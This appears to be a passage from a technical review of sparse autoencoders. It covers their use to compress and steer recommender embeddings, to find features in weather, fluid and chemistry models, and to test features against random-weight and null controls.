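Engineers who build recommender systems use sparse autoencoders to make embeddings smaller. Unlike explaining a diagnosis, this does not require features to have correct names. Other researchers apply the method to recommenders for the usual purposes of finding out what a model has learned and changing its output.

Many recommenders give every user and every item an embedding in the same space and recommend the items closest to the user. In one simple design, a user's embedding is the sum of the embeddings of everything they have chosen. Someone who watched films at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) is at (1.8, 0.6). The dot product of the user's embedding with a new film at (0.6, 0.8) is 1.56, and with one at (0, 1) it is 0.6, so the system recommends the first. Collaborative filtering learns embeddings only from records of who chose what, while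 other systems compute them from an item's text, pictures or sound.

### Storing an embedding as a short list

A dense embedding of 256 numbers takes up 1,024 bytes at the usual four bytes per number. Suppose a TopK autoencoder rewrites it as 32 active features out of 4,096. The system stores only the strength and position of each active feature, at four bytes each, so the embedding shrinks to 256 bytes. For 100 million items, the total falls from 102.4 to 25.6 gigabytes. Searching can also be faster, because comparing two sparse embeddings takes at most 32 multiplications instead of 256.

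The main alternative to a sparse code is a shorter dense embedding. *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022) trains a model so that the first part of each embedding also works on its own, and the user can cut off the rest. (Matryoshka sparse autoencoders apply the same nesting to dictionaries.) A Matryoshka embedding cut to 64 numbers takes up 256 bytes, the same as a sparse code with 32 active entries out of 4,096. The embedding uses the same 64 dimensions for every item, while the sparse code can use a different 32 for each, which leaves more room for details that matter to only a few items.

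### A live test on a catalogue of 100 million items

Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues (2025), in *The Future is Sparse*, tested this at Recombee, which provides recommendations as a service. The client was a media company with about 100 million items, many of which nobody had clicked on, so the system relied on embeddings of the items' content. They randomly assigned users to four versions of the system, with about 8.5 million users each, and measured how often users clicked on recommendations.

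| Embedding | Stored per item | Size for 100 million items | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, the older model | 512 numbers | 204.8 GB | Baseline |
| Nomic, the newer model | 768 numbers | 307.2 GB | +4.86% |
| Nomic, cut by the Matryoshka method | 64 numbers | 25.6 GB | +1.89% |
| Nomic, compressed by a sparse autoencoder | 32 numbers and their positions | 25.6 GB | +3.44% |

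The autoencoder made the embeddings 12 times smaller and kept about 71% of the newer model's gain, significantly more in statistical terms than the 39% kept by the Matryoshka version. The autoencoder also left the embedding model unchanged and took about 100 seconds to train on one graphics processor.

This is strong evidence that the method works in practice, although it comes from one client and from the company that developed the method. The live test also did not include quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. At four bits per number, the full 768-number embedding would take 384 bytes. Kasalický and colleagues acknowledge that quantization is widely used and compresses well, but note it needs suitable hardware and further training.

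The test did not depend on what the features meant, and the researchers did not name any. They also adapted the autoencoder for search by keeping the entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, and by training it to preserve the angle of each embedding but not its length. A dictionary of directions that meant nothing to a person would have done just as well if it had preserved the same similarities, so success at compression is not evidence that people can interpret the features.

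Comparing sparse codes directly also loses some information. In the three-direction dictionary from the beginning, the codes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a dot product of zero, while the directions they represent have a dot product of −0.5. Kasalický and colleagues tested a correction that uses a table of the dot products between all pairs of directions. It gave the best accuracy in their offline tests, but with 32 active features it takes about 32², or 1,024, multiplications per comparison. The live test compared the codes directly, which is faster.

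### Comparisons at equal size

Two months earlier, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had reported larger advantages over Matryoshka embeddings in *Beyond Matryoshka*. Their method, Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR), adds a term to the autoencoder's loss that pushes the codes of different items apart. When they tested it on matching pictures with captions, using the same image-and-text model as the starting point for every method, CSR beat Matryoshka embeddings in all 24 comparisons.

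Each comparison used the same number of active dimensions for both methods. That is reasonable for comparing search time, which was similar, but a sparse code also requires storing the position of each active feature. With four-byte positions, 64 active features take up as much space as 128 dense numbers. The results allow 16 comparisons at equal storage, of which CSR wins only 8 and an ordinary sparse autoencoder wins 2. CSR still has the advantage of training 1.1 million parameters instead of the model's 86 million.

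The text results have a different problem, which is that CSR compressed embeddings from NV-Embed-V2, while the Matryoshka embeddings came from other models, many of them much weaker. The comparison with NV-Embed-V2's full embeddings is more informative. On a collection of financial questions, the retrieval score fell from 62.7 with all 4,096 numbers to 57.5 with 32 CSR features and 49.2 with an ordinary autoencoder. Accuracy fell less when banking queries were sorted by topic, from 92.2% to 91.0% with CSR and 88.1% with the ordinary autoencoder.

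A successor, *CSRv2* (2026), reports that two active features can match a 32-number Matryoshka embedding, which would reduce storage from 128 bytes to 16. To do this, it fine-tunes the whole embedding model and uses labelled data, so it loses the convenience of leaving the original model unchanged.

Engineers who are willing to retrain the recommender may not need an autoencoder. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, Vančura, Spišák and colleagues (2026) modified ELSA, a collaborative-filtering model that represents users as sums of items. During training, they kept only the largest entries of each item's embedding, gradually lowering the number kept. Starting with few entries would probably have left many dimensions dead. They compared their method with the Recombee autoencoder, which several of them had also worked on.

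The table shows nDCG, which is highest when the items a user chose are at the top of the list. All the compressed versions use 256 bytes per item.

| Method | Books | MovieLens | Netflix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELSA, 3,200 to 13,000 bytes | 0.489 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| ELSA trained with 64 dimensions | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.349 |
| ELSA compressed afterwards by an autoencoder | 0.420 | 0.378 | 0.326 |
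| EASE, a related model, with only its largest weights | 0.473 | 0.404 | 0.377 |
| ELSA trained to be sparse | 0.483 | 0.412 | 0.382 |

On both film datasets, the autoencoder did worse than a smaller dense model at every size except 64 bytes. Its good result in the live test may therefore not carry over to embeddings learned from people's choices. Training for sparsity from the start did best at every size tested.

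### Recommending items that nobody has chosen yet

*Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (Meehan and Pauwels, posted July 2026) cites the Recombee test as a sign that sparse embeddings are practical. A "cold" item is a new one with no record of who likes it, so the system has to work out its embedding from its content.

They argue that sparsity can improve recommendations as well as save space. Suppose a listener has played 100 pop songs and one piano sonata, and a new sonata comes out. Its similarity to the old sonata is 0.9 and its similarity to each pop song is 0.02. When the system adds these up, the pop songs contribute 2.0, more than twice as much as the old sonata. Sparse embeddings of unrelated items often share no active dimensions, so their similarity is exactly zero and they add nothing to the total.

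Their network turns an item's text, images, audio or video into 1,024 numbers and adds a copy with the signs reversed, so that strong negative values are not lost in the next step. A function called sparsemax then sets low values to zero and makes the rest add up to one, and the system keeps the 32 largest. Training rewards embeddings that predict which items the same people choose. The network uses the TopK rule from sparse autoencoders but is not one itself, because it never reconstructs its input.

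Meehan and Pauwels compared the best sparse version with the best dense version that used the same amount of storage and similar training. They measured nDCG for the top 20 recommendations.

| Dataset | Dense | Sparse without sparsemax | Best sparse | Gain over dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.084 | 16.6% |
| Electronics | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 38.5% |
| Music | 0.077 | 0.105 | 0.135 | 75.5% |
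| Short videos | 0.061 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 21.7% |

On every dataset, at least one sparse version also beat dense embeddings with 16 times the storage. The gain was largest for music, where people had the most varied interests, which fits the noise explanation. Sparsemax accounted for about half of the gain there and little elsewhere. The researchers picked the "new" items at random instead of by release date, so the test did not cover changes in taste over time.

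When a dimension of the music embeddings was active, its best-matching genre was typically about 14 times as likely as usual. But that genre was chosen from 100 for each dimension, and rare genres can produce high ratios by chance. A comparison with shuffled genre labels would show how much of the match is real.

### Features as search terms

Search engines face a similar storage problem, and older ones solved it with an index that lists the documents containing each word. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) replaced words with the features of a sparse autoencoder, so that a modern model's embeddings could be stored in the same kind of index. In *Latent Terms* (2026), Clavié, Lee and colleagues note that this method lost much of the model's accuracy. They trained their autoencoder on the activation for each token instead of one vector for the whole text. It has 32,768 features, of which 16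 are active per token.

They then used BM25, a standard formula from the 1990s that gives rare words more weight. A term that appears in n of N documents gets this weight:

IDF = log((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

Clavié and colleagues treated each feature as a term and the square root of its strength as the number of times the term appears. Taking the square root limits very high values. In a collection of a million documents, a term found in half of them has a weight of zero, and a term found in only ten documents has a weight of about 11.5.

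The method matched comparable search models trained to produce weighted lists of words. It also beat the usual way of searching for both single-vector models the group tested. The gain was especially large on LIMIT, a benchmark where the best single-vector models find under 10% of the relevant documents in their top 20 results and ordinary BM25 finds over 95%. Some features corresponded to particular words and others to narrow or broad meanings. BM25 needs some features to be rarer than others and to appear in the right documents, but they don't have to be understandable.

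### Finding genres and tastes

Researchers were using sparse autoencoders to interpret recommenders by November 2024, when Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied four recommenders on data about groceries, films, music and local businesses. Each autoencoder had 1,024 features.

The group named the features with the describe-and-predict test, using five cases where a feature was strongly active and five where it was not. A description passed if predictions based on it were right in at least eight of the ten cases. Between 9% and 23% of the descriptions passed, depending on the recommender and dataset, compared with about 5% expected from random guessing. Human experts rated only descriptions that had passed, giving them an average score of 3.89 out of 4.

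Klenitskiy, Polev and colleagues (2025) checked features against known film genres in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*. Their main model predicts the next film a person will watch, much as a language model predicts the next word, and was trained only on records of who watched which films. For each genre, they found the feature whose strength correlated best with it. The average correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the model's own neurons and 0.7 for linear probes trained on genre labels. Horror had the highest correlation, at 0.71, and crime the lowest, at 0.29.

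Some features matched categories that the genre labels didn't cover, including Japanese animation, the Star Wars series and films from the 1980s. But the code was not very sparse, since about 102 features were active at a time and the original activation had only 64 numbers. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction lowered nDCG, a measure of ranking quality, from 0.100 to 0.098. A sparser code with 29 active features lowered it to 0.095.

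Vančura and colleagues also named groups of books that shared a dominant dimension in their sparse model, such as children's classics and detective fiction. They acknowledge judging these groups only by inspection. *SAERec* (2026) uses features during recommendation itself, as possible intentions behind a person's choices.

### Changing the recommendations

Klenitskiy and colleagues raised the science-fiction feature for a person whose list contained mostly action films and thrillers. At a very high setting, every recommendation was science fiction, but many were also action films or thrillers, so the recommendations still reflected the person's tastes. Across all users, moderate changes usually lowered nDCG by less than 10%, while large ones could lower it much more. Steering with linear probes worked about as well overall, though the features did better for westerns and worse for children's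 films.

Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, put a sparse autoencoder inside two collaborative-filtering models, ELSA and MultVAE. They rescale a user's feature strengths to add up to one, giving z, and mix in the chosen feature:

z′ = (1 − α)z + αe

Here e is 1 for that feature and 0 for all others. With α = 0.15, the user's existing tastes still have 85% of the weight. For a fan of classic Hollywood films and musicals, raising a "love story" feature led to recommendations of *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*.

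When recommending films, ELSA kept 94% of its nDCG with 32 active features, and 97% when the autoencoder was trained to preserve angles. MultVAE lost much more accuracy, and one way of choosing its features failed to steer it at all because it picked the same feature for many tags. The group therefore thinks Wang and colleagues are too optimistic that the method can be used with every recommender.

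To test steering more widely, Spišák and colleagues held back some of each user's films and found the tag that most distinguished them from the user's earlier choices. Steering towards that tag imitates a person who already knows what they want to watch. Mild steering of ELSA gave relevant recommendations that matched the tag better. Prompting, which worked better than features on language models, is not an option here because these recommenders don't take written instructions. But a service with tagged films could simply raise the scores of films with the right tag, and the group did not compare its method with that.

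Features can also represent something that no item label describes. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026), in *From Insight to Intervention*, wanted a recommender to show less popular items more often. They created artificial users who had chosen only popular items and others who had chosen only unpopular ones, then compared how strongly each feature responded to the two groups:

d = (mean for popular − mean for unpopular)/typical standard deviation

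They lowered features with a high positive d and raised those with a strongly negative one. As a control, they made the same changes to randomly chosen features. In both cases, they allowed nDCG to fall by at most 10%. They then measured the share of the catalogue that appeared in at least five people's recommendations. The table shows the results for features with d above 1 or below −1.

| Dataset | Chosen features | Random features |
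|---|---|---|
| Films | 56.5% | 47.9% |
| Beers | 29.4% | 24.1% |
| Restaurants | 35.9% | 34.0% |

Choosing the right features clearly helped for films and beers, where the method also balanced variety and accuracy better than several existing ways of reordering recommendations. For restaurants the advantage was small, and with a stricter threshold for d the random features did slightly better. Ahmadov and Mansoury did not test the simplest alternative, subtracting the average difference between the two groups of artificial users from each user's embedding without an autoencoder.

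## Weather, fluid and chemistry models, 2025 and 2026

Weather and fluid models predict continuous fields, such as the temperature, pressure and wind at every point on a map. These fields contain no words and few labelled objects, and physicists disagree about what counts as a distinct structure in a moving fluid. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) mentions competing definitions based on how a flow carries material, how much a pattern compresses the data and how predictable it is.

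Scientists know many of the equations that govern weather, fluids and chemistry. They can therefore calculate whether a forecast is still physically possible after someone edits a feature, a kind of check that doesn't exist for edited pictures or sentences.

### Cyclones and sea ice in GraphCast

GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. It works on a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe, and each of its 16 layers produces an activation of 512 numbers at every point. MacMillan and Ouellette trained TopK autoencoders on the activations from layer 8, using 40 years of weather data. Their main dictionary has 4,096 features, 32 of which are active at each point.

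Some features were easy to recognise on a map, such as one for the tropical rain belt near the equator. Two others followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. The researchers suggest that GraphCast infers it, but they have shown only a correlation. Polar temperatures also have a yearly cycle, so a feature for cold could follow the same curve. Testing the features on years with unusually little ice for the season would give better evidence.

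Another group of features marked positions on GraphCast's mesh, where some points have more long-range connections than others. These features reflect the model's design rather than the weather. As a control, the researchers also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. That autoencoder's features still followed daily and yearly cycles because the weather data does, so such cycles are not evidence that a model has learned anything.

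MacMillan and Ouellette then compared features with existing maps of extreme weather. The best feature for tropical cyclones had an F1 score of 0.48, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, a neuron scored 0.30 and was competitive with the features. No feature matched blocking, where a stationary area of high pressure diverts the weather for days, and the best score was 0.1.

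*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the cyclone analysis with five autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. The best feature's typical F1 score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. It was far ahead of the second-best feature in one autoencoder but barely ahead in another.

They also took the feature in each layer that best matched the cyclones' current positions and compared its activity with their positions six hours later. From layer 8 onward, the activity matched the later positions better than the current ones. This is convincing because this choice of features should have favoured the opposite result. It also makes sense for a model that has to produce a six-hour forecast.

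Blocking may have been missing from GraphCast's dictionary because of the autoencoder's design. Cheon (2026) argues in *Beyond Linear Superposition* that ReLU is too simple for weather, and replaces it with a curve that the autoencoder learns separately for each feature. On SONNY, a smaller weather model, the modified autoencoder learned a feature for the European heatwave of June 2019, which occurred under a blocking high. The closest feature in an ordinary autoencoder was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. Both autoencoders learned a feature for Typhoon Mangkhut.

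The new design used 975 of its 1,024 features, while the ordinary autoencoder used 566. But the ordinary autoencoder was trained with an L1 penalty and without the extra term that MacMillan and Ouellette had added to revive dead features. It may have missed the heatwave because nearly half of its features were dead, rather than because it used ReLU.

### Strengthening a hurricane

To test whether their cyclone feature affects forecasts, MacMillan and Ouellette changed its strength at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Increasing it made the winds stronger and the central pressure lower, and decreasing it did the opposite. At the highest setting, a 50% increase, the storm grew out of control. At the other settings, it kept roughly the same path and died away over land.

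They then checked the edited forecasts against physical laws. The forecasts largely conserved mass, and air pressure still matched the weight of the air above. A third check applies to cyclones in particular. The slope of the pressure field has to balance the forces on the circling wind:

g·dZ/dr = v²/r + fv

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the eye, v is the wind speed, g is gravity and f reflects the Earth's rotation. For a wind of 50 metres per second, 50 kilometres from the eye of a storm in the Gulf of Mexico, the two terms on the right are about 0.050 and 0.003. If the wind speeds up by 10%, their sum rises by 20%, so the surface must slope 20% more steeply. At moderate settings, the edited storms kept this balance.

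This is a much stricter test than looking at the forecast, but the feature may not fully explain the result. GraphCast has eight more layers after the edit and learned from weather that obeys these laws, so it might restore the balance after almost any moderate change, as MacMillan and Ouellette note. Edits of the same size in random directions would help to settle this, but the study does not report any. Still, the experiment shows that the feature influences the strength of a storm.

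### Features that fade in a fluid model

Polymathic AI trained Walrus, a foundation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 19 kinds of simulation, from astrophysics to acoustics. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) studied the model on a simple case, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 22,528 features on the middle of the model's 40 blocks.

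The researchers used enstrophy, the total squared local rotation in the fluid, to decide which features to examine. They added up each feature's activity over the whole flow at each time step and compared this sum with the enstrophy. The highest rank correlation was 0.85. When they shuffled the enstrophy values in time, 99% of the correlations were below 0.30. But with the unshuffled values, about 10% of all features exceeded 0.30 (6% according to a caption in the paper), so enstrophy did little to narrow the search.

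The shuffling probably set the threshold too low. In an unforced two-dimensional flow, viscosity makes enstrophy fall throughout the simulation. Any feature that weakens steadily over the same period will have a rank correlation near 1 with enstrophy, whatever the feature responds to. Shuffling the time steps destroys such trends, so the test cannot rule out a shared trend as the cause of the correlation.

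On maps of the flow, some features filled the channels between vortices or followed one side of a boundary. The top ten features looked very similar early in two simulations with different viscosities, but not at later time steps. A feature's pattern could change completely from one step to the next. In a third simulation, the top features had no clear patterns.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not identify the cause. One possibility is Walrus's own predictions, which contained too much fine detail and too little medium-scale structure. The model might also spread its information over many weak features, or the fault might lie with the autoencoder or the choice of a single layer. The researchers warn that with over 20,000 features, people can easily find the patterns they expect. They did not edit any features to test their effects, so the study cannot show whether Walrus uses them.

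### Molecules written as text

Chemistry language models take molecules written in a notation called SMILES, in which ethanol is CCO. Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SMI-TED, which converts a molecule into a single vector of 768 numbers and can convert the vector back into SMILES. They trained an autoencoder with 6,144 features on 5 million molecules and looked for features that detect common chemical groups. The table shows five of the 14 groups.

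| Chemical group | Share of molecules | F1, best feature | F1, best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alkyl carbon | 88.3% | 0.945 | 0.938 |
| Carbonyl | 51.2% | 0.745 | 0.735 |
| Hydroxyl | 39.6% | 0.838 | 0.654 |
| Thiol | 1.0% | 0.900 | 0.135 |
| Nitrate | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.056 |

The features' advantage is largest for rare groups, as superposition would predict. Answering "yes" for every molecule would score about 0.938 for alkyl carbon. The perfect score for nitrate is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers split their data into five parts and reported the best result. If they used 10,000 molecules, as in several of their other tests, each part would contain about two nitrates.

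Because SMI-TED can write molecules, Cohen and colleagues could directly test the causal effects of its features. They set one feature at a time to zero and converted the vector back into SMILES. This produced new, chemically valid molecules for 749 of 2,501 features. For example, removing a carbonyl feature replaced the carbonyl group with a chain of five carbon atoms and left the rest of the molecule unchanged. The study gives examples of such edits but does not count how often they removed the group the feature was supposed to represent.

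The paper's most ambitious claim is about a feature that was strongly active on three molecules, all of which act on the same three opioid receptors. Two of the molecules are closely related, but the third has a different structure. The researchers searched thousands of features for the one whose molecules shared the most biological targets, so a group of three could easily be a coincidence.

Some features of chemistry models represent the notation rather than the molecule. In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026), Kenneth, Adams and colleagues examined MolFormer, another model that reads SMILES, and found that many features in its early layers tracked a symbol's position in the text. SMILES allows the same molecule to be written in different ways, so ethanol can be CCO or OCC. Rewriting a molecule in this way changed the features more than introducing errors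 that made the text invalid, even though the rewritten text described the same molecule.

MolFormer's features were still useful for prediction. Simple models based on them did best on 16 of 21 tasks about how drugs behave in the body, while models based on MolFormer's activations did best on four. The most important feature for predicting DNA damage responded to bonds between nitrogen atoms, which chemists already associate with such damage.

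### Known science and simpler methods

Most of the named features match something scientists could already measure, partly because the researchers used those measurements to find them. None of these studies reports a new physical or chemical law. The shift towards the future position of cyclones in GraphCast's later layers is a new finding, but about the model rather than the atmosphere.

Principal component analysis can also recover known physics. Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, applied it to a smaller version of GraphCast. When they fitted it to activations around one area of low pressure over North America, the main component showed paired positive and negative patches at similar areas across the northern hemisphere. When they fitted it to activations over part of Africa, the main component closely followed humidity over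 much of the tropics. They judged these matches by eye and did not compare them with an autoencoder's results.

Cohen and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features with principal components and neurons, using 1,613 numerical descriptions of molecules. On average, each description correlated with 1.1 principal components, 6.4 features and 65.8 neurons, so PCA was the most compact. They still prefer the features, because the 100 strongest matches involved 100 different features but only three components. Many of the descriptions overlap, however, so a few components may summarise them well.

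Features and neurons predicted toxicity about equally well, scoring 0.606 and 0.603. The study did not test PCA. It reports that only 19 features were significant predictors, compared with 213 neurons. The count of 19 is not reliable, because chance alone should make about 307 of the 6,144 features look significant at the 5% level the study used, and the data covered only 3,742 molecules, fewer than the number of features.

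Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, compared the methods on small networks that learn to solve a known equation, taking a position x and a time t and returning the solution u there. The researchers matched features to solutions they had calculated independently, and the best correlation was 0.951. Removing a feature produced a change in the solution that was 1.2 to 4.2 times more spatially concentrated than the change from removing a principal or independent component.

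That second result follows largely from how they set up the test. They used the last hidden layer, and the output is a weighted sum of its activations. Removing a share α of feature k therefore changes the solution by:

Δu(x,t) = −α·cₖ·zₖ(x,t)

Here zₖ is the feature's strength, and cₖ is the same at every point, so the map of the change is the map of the feature's activity. Training for sparsity makes features inactive over much of the map, while principal components are rarely zero, so the features' effects will be more concentrated than those of principal components.

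The fairest comparison comes from Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*. They studied MeshGraphNet, a fast substitute for fluid simulations, on flow past a cylinder, which sheds vortices at regular intervals. Such a model can predict the right vortices but gradually get their timing wrong. To correct this, the researchers looked for pairs of features, a and b, that oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, and rotated them by an angle φ:

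a′ = a·cos φ − b·sin φ

b′ = a·sin φ + b·cos φ

If a = cos θ and b = sin θ, then a′ = cos(θ + φ), so the oscillation moves forward without changing size. The target was the model's own prediction shifted by eight frames, about a third of a cycle. The table shows the share of squared error each method removed and the remaining error relative to the typical size of the target velocity.

| Method | Error removed | Remaining error |
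|---|---|---|
| Rotating autoencoder features | 26.1% | 0.99 |
| Rotating principal components | 16.0% | 1.06 |
| Rotating raw activations | 4.1% | 1.13 |
| Adding a constant to features | 0.0% | 1.15 |
| Multiplying features by a constant | −118.6% | 1.71 |
| Fixing features at a constant | −494.1% | 2.81 |

The autoencoder beat PCA under the same procedure. Hu and colleagues chose their settings on the test data, but even their worst setting for the autoencoder removed 21.3% of the error, more than PCA's best. The autoencoder had more options for forming pairs, though, with 1,024 features compared with PCA's 128 components. The three methods that don't rotate pairs come from work on language and image models, and none helped here.

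The practical benefit is much less clear. Predicting zero velocity everywhere would give a remaining error of 1, so even the best result was poor. Because the target was the model's own prediction shifted by eight frames, reading the prediction at the shifted time would have matched it exactly, without an autoencoder or PCA.

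## Tests against random controls, 2025 and 2026

To find features, researchers in nearly every field have trained a dictionary with thousands of them, compared each feature with many labels and reported the best matches. This procedure can produce convincing matches even when the model has learned nothing.

Some matches between features and diagnoses arise by chance. Suppose a researcher has 100 scans, 16,384 features and a diagnosis unrelated to any of them. Most features will have a correlation with the diagnosis within about 0.1 of zero, but the largest correlation will be about 0.4. If the researcher searches 100 such diagnoses, the largest will be close to 0.5. On 100 new scans, the correlation between that same feature and diagnosis would be about zero.

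Other matches come from structure in the data, and they still appear when features are tested on new data. When Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of a protein model, hundreds of features still responded to a single kind of amino acid. Only a control with an untrained model can identify matches that come from the data's structure.

### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In some versions they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and in another they used the model before training. They trained autoencoders on each version and ran a form of the describe-and-predict test on 100 features from each. In this form of the test, a language model judged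 whether the right words were highlighted.

In the largest model, scores for random and trained weights overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, which also destroyed the structure of the text. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest model, and Bricken and colleagues had seen a clear difference in a one-layer model.

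A random network can preserve sparse structure that is already in its input. If an input is x = Dz, where z has few non-zero entries, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives:

Wx = (WD)z

The sparse list z stays the same and only the directions change, so an autoencoder can find features of the text in a network that has only scrambled it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their input sparser, but they don't determine which effect matters more.

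The features did differ in the range of words they responded to. In the trained models, this range was wider in later layers, while features from the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports another difference, in how unevenly a dictionary's directions cover the activation space. Dictionaries from the small model SmolLM2-135M were more uneven than those from a random copy in all ten layers tested, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

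Heap and colleagues conclude that average description scores are poor evidence of learning. They do not conclude that trained models contain nothing more than random ones. The problem may be worse for text than for other data. They cite a study of chess models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure with trained weights than with random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way most words are.

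### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the autoencoder instead of the model. They first made artificial activations so that they would know the true features. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 features from a set of 3,200. The autoencoders had the correct feature count and sparsity.

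When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a close match in its dictionary. The group then made some features up to 20,000 times as common as others, which is more realistic. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in this test, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

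Almost all the recovered features were common. With the frequencies the group used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an autoencoder can rebuild much of the data without finding the other features. This makes the method less useful for finding rare traits, as with the fish photographs.

### Partly random autoencoders

On real language models, where the true features are unknown, the group compared ordinary autoencoders with three partly random versions:

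- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- In the frozen encoder, random directions determine what activates each feature, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each feature direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

The main tests used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. On the describe-and-predict test of interpretability, the best partly random version scored 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90. In the probing test, a classifier had to detect a concept from a single feature. In the causal editing test, the researchers changed features to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still naming French as the language spoken there. The table shows results for BatchTopK with 160 active features.

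| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines match trained autoencoders relies on picking the best baseline for each test. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. Across two models and several designs, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a difference that was not significant could still be real.

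A near tie can also mean that the test is insensitive. The editing score averages success at changing one fact and success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained one.

The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random. With 2,304 numbers per activation, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given concept. The cosine limit of 0.8 lets the direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to raise its cosine with the concept to about 0.6. The encoder can also learn freely. The good scores therefore show that a feature can do well on these tests without an accurate direction, but not that random directions are as good as learned ones.

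The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for scientists who name features by what activates them. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would score 0.5. The trained autoencoder did far better, but in a large dictionary 30% is still thousands of features with plausible names and random activation patterns. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

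A feature can also pass a test that random controls fail and still have a misleading name. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers named features of two Pythia models, each after the next word that was most over-represented when the feature was active. All 16 artificial features, such as random directions, failed the naming test. The researchers then removed real features that had passed and measured the effect on text they had set aside. Removal hurt predictions of the named word more than other predictions for 45% of these features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often. The names carried real information, but more than half had no causal support. Some of those may still be right, because other features can make up for the one removed.

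### Different runs learn different features

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) measured how much the features of sparse autoencoders vary between training runs with different random starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of those features between runs. TopK autoencoders varied more than those with ReLU and an L1 penalty.

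Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability separately for each feature. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the small language model GPT-2. For each feature i in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7:

stabilityᵢ = matching runs / 95

The average was about 0.75, but most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the group removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words much more often than descriptions of stable ones (39% against 11%).

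Together, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. But each run divided that part differently. Bhalla and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation for curved concepts. A scientist may therefore be able to trust what a group of such features represents without trusting any one of them.

More data helps but has not solved the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a close match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was close to its final quality at 25 million, so a researcher who stops training when explained variance levels off may stop too early. The runs seem to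 have shared starting weights, since the features in two of the three example pairs had the same position in both dictionaries. Runs with different starting weights would probably agree less.

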